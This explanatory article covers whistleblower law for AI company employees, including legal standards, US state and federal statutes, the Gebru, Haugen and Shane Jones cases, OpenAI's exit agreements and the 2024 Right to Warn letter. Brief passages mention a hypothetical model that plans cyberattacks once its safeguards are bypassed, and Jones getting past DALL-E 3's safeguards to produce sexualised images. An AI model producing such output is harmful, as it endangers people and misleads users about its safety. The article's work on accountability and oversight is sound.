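# Whistleblower protections for AI employees: why advocates on present harms and on catastrophic risk both support them, and where they differ

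## What a whistleblower protection does, and who the two camps are

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports wrongdoing or danger they have seen from inside an organisation. A whistleblower protection is a legal rule that forbids the employer to punish that person for making certain reports, or to use a contract to prevent those reports. The Second Continental Congress passed the first American law of this kind in 1778, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), though for many years such laws had no enforcement procedure. Rules for the staff of AI companies are recent, and California, the European Union and the US Congress have each approached them differently.

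The case for whistleblower protections in AI begins with how little outsiders can see. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that often the only people able to identify a model's risks are those who helped create it. Fear of retaliation can keep those people quiet. Retaliation means dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or any other harm an employer imposes because someone made a report.

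Two groups that often disagree about AI policy have both asked for this protection. One works on harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring tools or chatbots that endanger children. The other fears that AI will help someone kill on a mass scale, or that humans will lose control of it. They disagree about which harms matter most, but the drafting of the law explains much of why both support it and how far they agree, because two people can both favour "protecting whistleblowers" and have quite different reports in mind.

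### The four parts of a whistleblower law

Any whistleblower protection law has to settle who is protected, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what remedy follows if the employer retaliates. Lawyers call these personal scope, material scope, channels and remedies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis of California's AI law by the legal research institute LawAI, covers each in turn.

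Personal scope, meaning whom a law protects, matters because some of the people most likely to find a problem are not employees. LawAI notes that AI companies often hire contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses), and a law that covers only employees leaves them out.

A reporting channel is whoever receives a disclosure, such as a manager, a board, a regulator, a legislature or the press. Most statutes list the channels they cover and don't protect a worker who reports to anyone else, even if the report is true and the matter is serious.

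Remedies usually include reinstatement, lost pay and legal costs. Much depends on the rules of proof, because an employer that punishes a worker for reporting will rarely admit it. Under the federal law for government staff, the worker has to show that the disclosure was a "contributing factor" in the decision. California's Labor Code can shift the burden of proof to the employer. New York law gives the employer a defence if it acted on other grounds.

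A report is a protected disclosure only when the law covers all three of these: who makes it, what it discloses and who receives it.

### Reports of law-breaking and reports of danger

Whistleblower laws differ most in what they protect workers for reporting. Under a legal-violation standard, the law protects a report only if the employee reasonably believes that someone broke a law. A restaurant cook would meet this standard by telling the health department that the owner fakes the refrigerator temperature logs that the local food code requires, because the cook can point to the rule the owner is breaking.

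A danger standard protects a report of serious danger to the public even if no law was broken. For example, a fairground mechanic might notice that the safety bars on a ride sometimes open under load. The ride passed its annual inspection, the inspection rules do not mention the bars, and the mechanic cannot name a law the owner has broken. A legal-violation standard would not protect the mechanic for reporting the fault, but a danger standard would.

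Both standards normally come with a test of reasonable belief, which protects a reporter who had good grounds for a concern even if it proves mistaken. For example, a pharmacy clerk who reports fraud after finding forty invoices that bill the same drug twice keeps the protection even if the second entry turns out to be a lawful correction. A clerk who passed on a rumour without looking at an invoice would probably lose it. Under the federal statute, as published on govinfo, the test is whether a "disinterested observer" who knew the same essential facts could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

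New York's older law shows why this test matters. It protected only workers who could prove an actual violation that created a substantial and specific danger to the public. The New York Appellate Division applied that rule in *Quirk v. Emergency Housing Group* (2003) and upheld the dismissal of a worker's claim. Under such a rule, employees must decide whether to speak without knowing whether a court will later agree that they were right. The present text, which the New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* dates to January 26, 2022, requires only a reasonable belief that there is either a violation or a danger.

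Bullock and Arnold give an AI case in which the choice of standard decides the outcome. A company trains a leading model, and a routine internal evaluation finds that a user who gets round its safeguards can make it plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to defeat, publicly misrepresents the test results and releases the model. An employee takes the real results to a government agency and loses their job. Bullock and Arnold say a creative prosecutor might find a violation of the law after a disaster, but when the employee reports, it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken one, and so whether the employee is protected. They wrote this shortly before California passed SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable models, which made some false statements of that kind illegal. The wider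 problem remains, because a company can release a dangerous product without lying about it.

Bullock and Arnold concede that a danger standard drawn too broadly might let disgruntled staff take technical secrets to a competitor. American danger rules therefore tend to require that the danger be "substantial and specific", and Bullock and Arnold expect that wording to exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. This would be a problem for people who worry mainly about models that haven't been built yet.

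### What an American employee starts from

Almost everywhere in the United States, private employment is "at will," meaning an employer can dismiss a worker at any time, without explanation, for any reason the law doesn't forbid. An employee who is fired after warning of a danger therefore has to find a specific statute or court-made rule that forbids the dismissal.

Contracts add to the risk. A nondisclosure agreement requires a worker to keep company information confidential, and a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign very broad versions of both or lose equity they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold think courts might well refuse to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower, but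 the threat of a lawsuit can discourage even someone who would win it.

No single federal statute fills the gap. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, enforces more than twenty whistleblower laws, which cover airlines, food safety, nuclear plants, pipelines, railroads, securities, tax and other fields. Protections vary significantly by sector, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law* explains, and the older laws often differ from the newer ones. A few protect reports of danger in a single industry. Railroad workers, for instance, may report "hazardous safety or security conditions". AI is not among the fields OSHA's laws cover, so an engineer at an AI company can rely on a federal statute to report securities fraud but generally not to report a dangerous model. Private-sector statutes mostly don't cover warnings about AI safety, according to *Congress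 Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

State law then matters a great deal, especially in California, where much of the industry works. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code covers every industry. According to the text on FindLaw, an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a federal or state statute, or of a federal, state or local rule. The employee may report it to a government or law-enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also forbids company policies that prevent such reports, and it protects workers who refuse to take part in illegal activity or whose employer suspects they are about to report. An employer that retaliates can owe the worker a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, in addition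 to other remedies.

Besides not covering lawful dangers, section 1102.5 has two other weaknesses for AI staff. LawAI reads it as excluding contractors. It also does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching trade secret confidentiality, and a company might well call the evaluation results or training details that would prove a warning true trade secrets. SB 53 has since added a danger standard for some employees of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, but only above a high threshold of possible harm.

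New York's general law is broader. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects a worker who reports a violation or something the worker reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*). It covers former employees and independent contractors. LawAI reads it as covering significant harm to even one person, though a court might require more, since the statute's wording is "public health or safety". Remedies include reinstatement, lost wages and, for wilful violations, punitive damages.

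Under New York's whistleblower law, section 740, a worker must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem before going to a public body. The exceptions include an imminent and serious danger to the public, a likely cover-up and a risk to the welfare of a child, so a worker with an urgent catastrophic warning and one with evidence about a chatbot's effect on teenagers might both be able to skip this step. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a confidential portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). An employee who uses the portal without first telling a supervisor would need one of the exceptions to keep section 740's protection.

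The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants who disclose a violation of law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Its sponsor, Senator Carl Levin, cited surveys from 1980 and 1983 in which about 70 percent of federal employees who knew of fraud, waste or abuse had not reported it. If no law or secrecy order restricts the information, the Act's main clause does not require employees to disclose it to any particular recipient. But the Act excludes the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, whose staff depend on separate rules, and it does not cover private companies. A civil servant who tests an AI model for the government could therefore report a danger under the Act, but an engineer at the company that built the model could not.

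### The two camps

Present-harm advocates are civil-rights, labour, consumer and child-safety groups, and AI ethics researchers. They focus on people harmed by systems already in use, such as applicants screened out by biased models, workers managed by algorithms, and people whose faces or data companies took without consent and who have no way to appeal. In their view, these failures are seldom only technical, because institutions build old inequalities into data and products, and software then repeats them at scale. They therefore believe any remedy must hold companies accountable and give the people affected a say. Many also object that money, talent and attention go to speculative disasters such as human extinction while people already harmed wait for justice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this the distraction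 argument.

Catastrophic-risk advocates focus on mass-casualty misuse of AI, such as help with a biological weapon, and on loss of human control over it. Their ideas grew out of work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more capable than people, and much of their research belongs to the field of AI safety. If the worst outcomes would be irreversible, evidence from victims would come too late, so these advocates study what models can do and whether anyone can reliably oversee them. Some of them complain that the other camp's demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" can be too loose for an engineer to act on, a complaint Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument.

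Many people belong to both camps. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent had a mixed record. That figure probably overstates the overlap, since one paper with a keyword from each list was enough to classify an author as mixed. In the same data, 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one camp. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not draw a sharp line between catastrophic harms and other harms.

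The two camps mostly ignore each other in print. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from both fields and used a language model, with human checks, to classify how each paper treated the other field. They classified 95.4 percent as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. These counts cover research papers, in which unions, parents' groups and lobbyists hardly appear, so they are at best a rough guide to who works with whom in a legislature.

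Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about missing transparency and weak governance, although ethics papers mostly treat governance as a way to assign liability, and safety papers treat it as a way to make systems robust. Whistleblower protection addresses these shared concerns. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, names it as a key instrument for increasing transparency. People can want to know what insiders know without agreeing on which harm is worst. It is harder for them to agree on a standard for which disclosures to protect, because discrimination and wage theft are already illegal in many forms, while much of what catastrophic-risk advocates fear becomes illegal only once the damage is done.

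## Why advocates on present harms wanted insiders protected

Present-harm advocates asked technology companies to protect whistleblowers more than five years before staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the subject in June 2024. In December 2018, *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) called for protections for "conscientious objectors, employee organizing, and ethical whistleblowers". Its publisher, the AI Now Institute, is a research centre at New York University that studies AI's social effects. Meredith Whittaker, one of the institute's founders, also worked at Google.

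Whittaker and colleagues wanted workers to have a right to know what they were building and a right to refuse the work on ethical grounds without retaliation. They wanted companies to protect conscientious objectors, such as people unwilling to work on military or policing contracts, and anyone who raised ethical concerns or blew the whistle in the public interest.

These advocates were drawing on a year of leaks. In March 2018 the press reported that Google was building AI for Project Maven, a Pentagon drone surveillance programme. Employees protested, and in June the company said it would abandon the work. The press then revealed Project Dragonfly, a version of Google's search engine that would have let the Chinese government censor and monitor users, and more than 700 employees publicly signed a call to cancel it. Whittaker and colleagues attribute much of this activism to insiders who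 talked to journalists, because the leaks gave outside researchers and campaigners facts to work from.

A law that protects only reports of illegal conduct would have done little for those insiders. An engineer who objected to Project Maven on moral grounds would have struggled to name a law that Google was breaking. Many of the leaks also went to journalists, and few statutes protect disclosures to the press. So AI Now was asking for broader protection than most whistleblower law offers. But it asked companies to provide that protection, and a company can withdraw its own policy.

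In April 2019 Whittaker and a colleague, Claire Stapleton, said Google had retaliated against them for helping organise a walkout of 20,000 employees the previous November. According to Fortune (2019), Whittaker wrote that she would have had to give up her AI ethics work, including her work at AI Now, to stay at Google. Stapleton wrote that two months after the walkout she learned she would lose half the people who reported to her. Google denied retaliating. The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation, later repeated AI Now's recommendation and condemned retaliation against technology workers.

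### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and several colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models, including their environmental cost and biases that are hard to find. Gebru's manager approved it before she submitted it to a conference, according to the whistleblower support group AIWI. In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to retract the paper or take the Google authors' names off it, according to *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021).

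Gebru told Kacholia that she would resign after a transition period if Google did not address her concerns. Google refused her conditions and accepted her resignation immediately, Fortune (2020) reported. It also objected to an email she had sent to an internal list. Google says she resigned, but Gebru says she was fired. By mid-December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition calling her removal "unprecedented research censorship", according to MIT Technology Review (2020). In a letter seen by Fortune (2020), her team asked Google to reinstate her and to stop making them report to Kacholia, in whom they had "lost trust".

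Google fired Mitchell on February 19, 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents out of the company. On March 8, the employee group Google Walkout for Change asked state and national lawmakers to strengthen whistleblower protections, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Google Employees Demand Stronger Whistleblower Protections for AI Researchers*. The group said researchers must be able to "call out harmful technology when they see it". It also wanted academic conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited, VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers* reported.

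Days before she left Google, Gebru asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on rules to protect AI ethics researchers as other laws protect whistleblowers. According to Brown, in *Ex-Google researcher*, she later told an MIT conference that whistleblower law was only part of what researchers needed. She also wanted better anti-discrimination law, because people from marginalised groups are often the ones who notice how a system will hurt people like them and push hardest against it. And she wanted labour law strong enough for researchers to organise against projects they thought were going badly wrong.

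Some of her supporters had doubts about the whistleblower proposal. Rumman Chowdhury, who ran a company that audits algorithms, supported more protection but thought whistleblowing should be a last resort, after companies had given staff a proper way to dissent. J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who ran a technology project at Columbia University, asked which workers such a law would cover. According to VentureBeat's *From whistleblower laws to unions*, she wanted a movement that included Uber drivers, warehouse workers and content moderators, and thought no "lone martyr" should have to take on a technology company.

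Even a fairly generous whistleblower law probably would not have protected Gebru. Her research paper, written for publication, did not accuse Google of breaking a law. The British research institute IFOW made a similar point in January 2021, when it proposed widening the UK's protections in response to her case. Google, unlike a public authority, had no positive duties to breach. New York's danger standard would not obviously have helped either, since much of the paper was about bias and energy use. Her case is better evidence that companies punish internal criticism than that an ordinary whistleblower law would stop them.

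Companies can also keep critics from learning anything worth reporting, and protection against retaliation does not help a researcher who never sees the evidence. VentureBeat's *How to create space for ethics in AI* (2020) describes a survey in which some ethics teams said their companies had kept them away from projects that needed their attention.

### Katyal's case for whistleblowing against biased algorithms

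Sonia Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, made a legal argument for protecting insiders before Gebru's departure. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2019) begins with the fact that people often can't tell when an algorithm has discriminated against them. In 2018 the ACLU filed a charge against Facebook with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The ACLU contended that Facebook's tools let employers show advertisements for jobs such as roofing and driving only to men. A woman who never saw the roofing advertisement had no rejection letter to complain about and might not have known the job existed. This makes it hard to find anyone to bring a case.

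Those who do suspect an algorithm then run into trade secrecy. The law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. Katyal points out that nobody can tell whether software meets this test without examining it, so most companies just assert that it does. Some also resist examination. The voting-machine company Diebold left North Carolina rather than obey a state law requiring it to place its source code with an approved third party.

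Testing a system from outside also carries legal risks. Four researchers wanted to create fake profiles to test whether job and housing websites discriminated by race or sex. They feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal computer-crime law, because the sites' terms of service forbade such profiles. They sued, and in 2018 a judge found that the Act prohibited less than they had feared but could still cover the fake accounts.

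An employee may be able to get around these obstacles, because they can see the code and training data and run the model on test cases. Katyal cites figures showing that employee tips led to the first detection of fraud in nearly 40 percent of cases, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits and 13.4 percent for management reviews. But bias may be harder to spot than fraud. A bookkeeper can recognize fraud from an invoice for goods that never arrived, while an engineer might need to know the race and sex of thousands of applicants to see that a hiring model puts one group at a disadvantage, and the company may never have collected that information.

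Katyal recommends using a clause in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also covers documents filed under seal in court. For example, an engineer at a bank might suspect that a loan model uses postcodes as a stand-in for race. The engineer could give the code to a lawyer and ask whether the model breaks fair-lending law. The bank could not sue over the trade secret, and its competitors would not see the code.

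Katyal thinks the clause could be useful because it protects both the secret and the person who reports it, and because "violation of law" covers consumer-protection and privacy statutes as well as civil-rights law. She also expects some companies to check their models more carefully if they know any engineer might consult a lawyer.

Katyal acknowledges that the clause has serious limits. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics or watchdog groups. Source code reveals little without the data that goes into it, and a company can respond to the risk of disclosure by letting fewer people see its models. The clause also does not excuse taking documents in bulk, and Katyal cites a court that refused to let disgruntled employees take proprietary papers this way. Google's stated reason for firing Mitchell shows how easily an employer can accuse someone of doing so.

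For the bank's engineer, though, the clause's biggest limit is that it blocks only a trade-secret claim. The bank could still dismiss the engineer, who would need another statute, such as section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, to challenge the dismissal. Katyal told VentureBeat in 2020 that existing law was "totally insufficient".

Her article also has a link to advocates focused on catastrophic risk. Its discussion of whistleblowing opens with a 2018 paper on malicious uses of AI from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom founded. The paper suggested studying whistleblower protections as a way to prevent misuse.

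### Frances Haugen and Shane Jones

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving the company in 2021. The documents showed that Facebook had studied harms that outsiders could only suspect. Its researchers had written that Instagram made body-image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, and staff had warned that a 2018 change to the post-ranking algorithm was rewarding outrage. Facebook said press reports misrepresented the research, and that the finding about girls applied only to those who already had such problems.

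Haugen gave documents to Congress, the *Wall Street Journal* and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and she testified before a Senate subcommittee in October 2021. Federal law protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, but no comparable statute protected an employee who reported that an app was bad for girls' mental health. Haugen's lawyers therefore argued that Facebook had misled its investors about what it knew. That approach depends on the company having misled investors. If Facebook had kept quiet about the safety of its products, the legal claim could have been much weaker even with the same harm to users.

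In December 2023, Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way past the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn, but took it down after, by his account, Microsoft's legal department told him to. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general, and in March to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency.

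Jones reported that Copilot Designer sometimes produced sexualised images of women when the user had not asked for them, for instance in response to a prompt about a car accident. It also made pictures of teenagers with assault rifles. Microsoft's Android app was nevertheless rated suitable for everyone. Jones asked the company to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, or at least to change the rating. Microsoft said it had internal channels for investigating such concerns.

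Anyone with access to Copilot Designer could have made similar pictures, but Jones, as an insider, could add that Microsoft had known about the problem and kept marketing the product as safe. This also mattered legally, because the FTC enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. If Microsoft had rated the app for adults only, his case that the company was breaking the law would have been weaker, even though the tool would have produced the same images.

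Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) describes Haugen and Gebru as part of a wider pattern in which a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, executives gradually lose interest and cut the team's funding, and some team members speak out. Haugen and Jones both tied their concerns to a law, but Gebru, whose paper warned about a whole class of technology, had no obvious law to cite.

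### The Silenced No More Act

Ifeoma Ozoma, who had worked on public policy at Pinterest, broke a nondisclosure agreement in 2020 to accuse the company of race and sex discrimination. California already limited secrecy agreements about sexual harassment and sex discrimination, but not about race discrimination. Ozoma, who is Black, therefore had more legal protection for talking about sexism at Pinterest than about racism.

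She helped draft the Silenced No More Act to close that gap. Governor Newsom signed it in October 2021, and it took effect the following January. The Act extends the earlier limits to harassment and discrimination on other grounds, including race, religion, disability and age. If a company asks a departing worker to sign a non-disparagement agreement that could restrict such speech, the agreement must say that the worker may still discuss unlawful acts in the workplace.

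The words "in the workplace" may limit what AI employees can disclose under the Act. A departing engineer can describe a manager's racist remarks, whatever the severance agreement says. It is much less clear whether the engineer can describe a face-recognition product that misidentifies Black shoppers, since those shoppers don't work for the company. The Act also lets employers protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace, so a warning about a dangerous but lawful model would not be protected.

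Ozoma has also drawn attention to the loss of health insurance, which contract law can't prevent. In the United States, people who lose their jobs often lose their coverage, and their families may too. She planned a guide for technology whistleblowers and a fund to pay for the medical and mental-health care of workers whose employers had pushed them out.

### An engineer who reports bias in a product sold to other employers

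Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Its retaliation rule, quoted by the Supreme Court in *Crawford v. Metropolitan Government* (on Midpage), forbids an employer to punish "any of his employees" for opposing "any practice made an unlawful employment practice" by the statute, or for taking part in a discrimination charge or investigation. The Court held in *Crawford* that an employee can oppose discrimination simply by describing it when the employer asks questions in an internal investigation, according to FindLaw's summary.

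Suppose an engineer at a supermarket chain tells a manager that the chain's CV-screening software marks down women. If the engineer reasonably believes this is illegal, Title VII forbids the chain to retaliate.

Now suppose the engineer works for the company that makes the software. She finds that it gives Black applicants lower scores at hundreds of client firms, and she loses her job after she tells her manager. Her employer has not turned down any of those applicants, and she does not work for the firms that have.

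The wording of Title VII favours her, because it covers opposition to "any practice" the statute makes unlawful, without specifying that the practice must be her own employer's. A federal appeals court read the rule this way in *McMenemy v. City of Rochester* (2001), where a city firefighter had investigated a harassment complaint from an employee of the firefighters' union. But Fisher Phillips' *10 Things You Need to Know About EEOC's New Retaliation Guidance* summarises the EEOC's test as a good-faith belief that "the employer conduct is, or could become, unlawful". A vendor could argue that this means its own conduct, though the summary is a law firm's paraphrase and the statute carries more weight.

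The engineer might also argue that her employer was itself discriminating. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a lawsuit go ahead against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that the company had acted as an agent of the employers that used it. If courts accept that theory, Title VII will apply directly to some vendors, and their engineers will be in much the same position as the engineer at the supermarket chain.

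She could still lose on the facts. A hiring test that disadvantages one group can be lawful if it is job-related and the business needs it, and the engineer may not know how each client uses the scores. If she finds the problem before the product goes on sale, no employer will have used it to reject anyone yet. The phrase "could become" in Fisher Phillips' summary would help her, but she would be relying on a prediction.

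She would also have to speak up. According to a statement on the EEOC website, one federal appeals court refused to treat inaction as opposition when employees had declined to sign releases of their legal claims. An engineer who quietly stopped working on the software might therefore have no protection, although AI Now had wanted companies to protect people who refused such work.

The gap is clearer outside hiring. Title VII protects employees who oppose unlawful employment practices, and selling a biased face-recognition system to the police isn't one. In *Wimmer v. Suffolk County Police Department* (1999), the court that later decided *McMenemy* held that Title VII did not protect a police officer who had reported colleagues' racist treatment of the public. An engineer who reports that a product discriminates against tenants, patients or suspects needs protection from another statute, such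 as California's section 1102.5.

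## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and the case from catastrophic risk

In April 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI, where he had worked on governance and safety for two years, because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached AGI, meaning AI that can do anything a human can. His departure led to the best-known call for whistleblower protection from people worried about catastrophic risk. He refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement because he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was not yet sure what he would say. In May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that refusing had cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets put the sum at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

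### OpenAI's exit agreements

On May 17 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported on the agreement OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. According to Christian's summary of Piper's report, *OpenAI Employees Forced to Sign NDA Preventing Them From Ever Criticizing Company*, staff had to promise never to criticise the company, and even admitting that the agreement existed would breach it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a LessWrong post that Adam Scholl co-wrote, quotes the main clauses. Staff agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever" and to accept liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, so a former employee who wrote a critical blog post could in theory have owed the company more than their total assets.

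Departing OpenAI employees were under pressure to sign because they risked losing equity. Technology start-ups pay staff partly in shares or similar units, which employees earn gradually. Once these have "vested", employees regard them as their own, like salary already received. OpenAI nevertheless told departing staff in its paperwork that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the company gave people only seven days to accept the agreement. A California employment lawyer told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

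OpenAI could also put pressure on departing staff through its control over equity sales. It was a private company, so staff could sell their equity only when it arranged a sale. After one departing employee rejected the first agreement and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI sent him new papers saying that people who did not sign could not take part in future sales. If he had not signed, he would have kept valuable equity with no way to sell it.

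OpenAI first responded that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. That could be true even if the threat had persuaded nearly everyone to sign. On May 18 Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the equity provision and wrote "i did not know this was happening and i should have" (Pixel Envy, *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). But in April 2023 Altman had signed documents that gave the company broad power over former employees' equity, though his signature does not prove that he had studied the terms. In a 2025 court declaration, Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to its competitor Anthropic, said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices, according to Fortune (2025).

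On May 23 OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). In a mutual provision, the company also promises not to criticise the employee.

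OpenAI did not withdraw its confidentiality agreements, which matter more to most whistleblowers. An employee who wants to reveal a failed safety test has to use confidential information, which a nondisclosure agreement already restricts. The non-disparagement clause mainly added a ban on criticism based on public facts. A former employee who had signed the exit agreement made this point in a comment on Scholl's post, and added that critics also feared informal reprisals, such as trouble for colleagues still at the company. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore gave him only part of the freedom he wanted, because he could criticise OpenAI but still had to keep the confidentiality promises he had made when he joined.

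For some time it was unclear who else could speak. Scholl's post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but only five had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. One former employee explained that the release did not clearly lift the secrecy clause, and had asked OpenAI for permission before mentioning it. Piper was "quite confident" that the company had released most people, because the former staff she was in touch with had told her so.

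Scholl also worried in the post about people who might have signed the agreements and had gone on to work at the US and British governments' AI safety institutes, where the public would want their honest opinion of OpenAI. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed one, replied that those jobs rarely involved criticising a particular company. He still thought it "highly inappropriate" for OpenAI to have used the agreements so widely. OpenAI's retreat did not change the law, and Bullock and Arnold point out that any frontier developer could propose similar terms again.

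### The letter of June 4

Less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of its thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees gave their names: Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Two other former employees and all four current employees signed anonymously. The remaining signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and had earlier worked at Anthropic.

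The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had contacted Kokotajlo after the Vox story, represented the group without charge.

The signatories listed harms ranging from "the further entrenchment of existing inequalities" to manipulation and misinformation to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". They cited sources from both camps. One was the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk. Another, from people associated with FAccT, a research conference on fairness and accountability, warned of "biased algorithms that deny life-saving healthcare".

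The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about their systems' abilities, safeguards and risks that outsiders did not. The companies had financial reasons to avoid oversight, weak duties to share this information with governments and no duty to share it with civil society. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements prevented employees from raising concerns with anyone except the companies. Ordinary whistleblower protections did not solve this, the signatories wrote, because they "focus on illegal activity", and many of the risks "are not yet regulated".

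Suppose a researcher at OpenAI's San Francisco office had found in June 2024 that an unreleased model could teach a novice to make a dangerous pathogen, and that managers planned to release it anyway. No American statute specifically required the company to test for that ability or to hold back a model that had it. For section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code to protect a report about the model, the researcher would have needed reasonable grounds to think the company was breaking some other law.

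The signatories' account of the law was roughly right for California's statute but too sweeping for the country. New York already protected some reports of dangers that broke no law. The whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn also pointed to public-policy exceptions, which let workers in about 45 states, including California, challenge a dismissal that conflicts with an important public policy. Kohn thought these exceptions should cover someone with "a valid concern that something could have a catastrophic impact", according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). That may be correct, but an engineer could use such an exception only after being dismissed, and would then have to persuade a court that it covered a new kind of danger.

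### The four principles

Like AI Now in 2018, Hilton and colleagues asked companies, not legislators, for voluntary commitments. They proposed four principles.

Under the first principle, a company would not make or enforce an agreement that forbids criticism over "risk-related concerns", and it would not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" covers refusing to let someone sell their equity as well as cancelling it.

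The second principle calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees could raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. An anonymous hotline that reached only the company's managers would not satisfy this principle.

The third principle is that companies should support open criticism. Employees could raise risk-related concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, as long as they protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders separates trade secrets, by which he means technical information that another organisation could use to copy a system, from the wider category of confidential information. The code used to train a model would be both confidential and a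 trade secret, while minutes of a meeting at which executives cut short a safety test would only be confidential.

Under the fourth principle, a company would not retaliate against someone who publicly shared confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Employees should first use the company's anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent organisation, but if no adequate process exists, they remain free to go straight to the public. This would give a company that disliked public disclosures a reason to build a good process. In either case, employees should not release more confidential information than they need to.

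Under the fourth principle, the researcher with the pathogen results would report them through the company's process if it had an adequate one. If the board then delayed the release until the safeguards worked, she would have no grounds to contact a newspaper. If everyone ignored her and the release went ahead, she could tell a journalist that the model had failed the test and that executives knew. She should not publish the prompts that produced the instructions, because the public could understand the danger without them.

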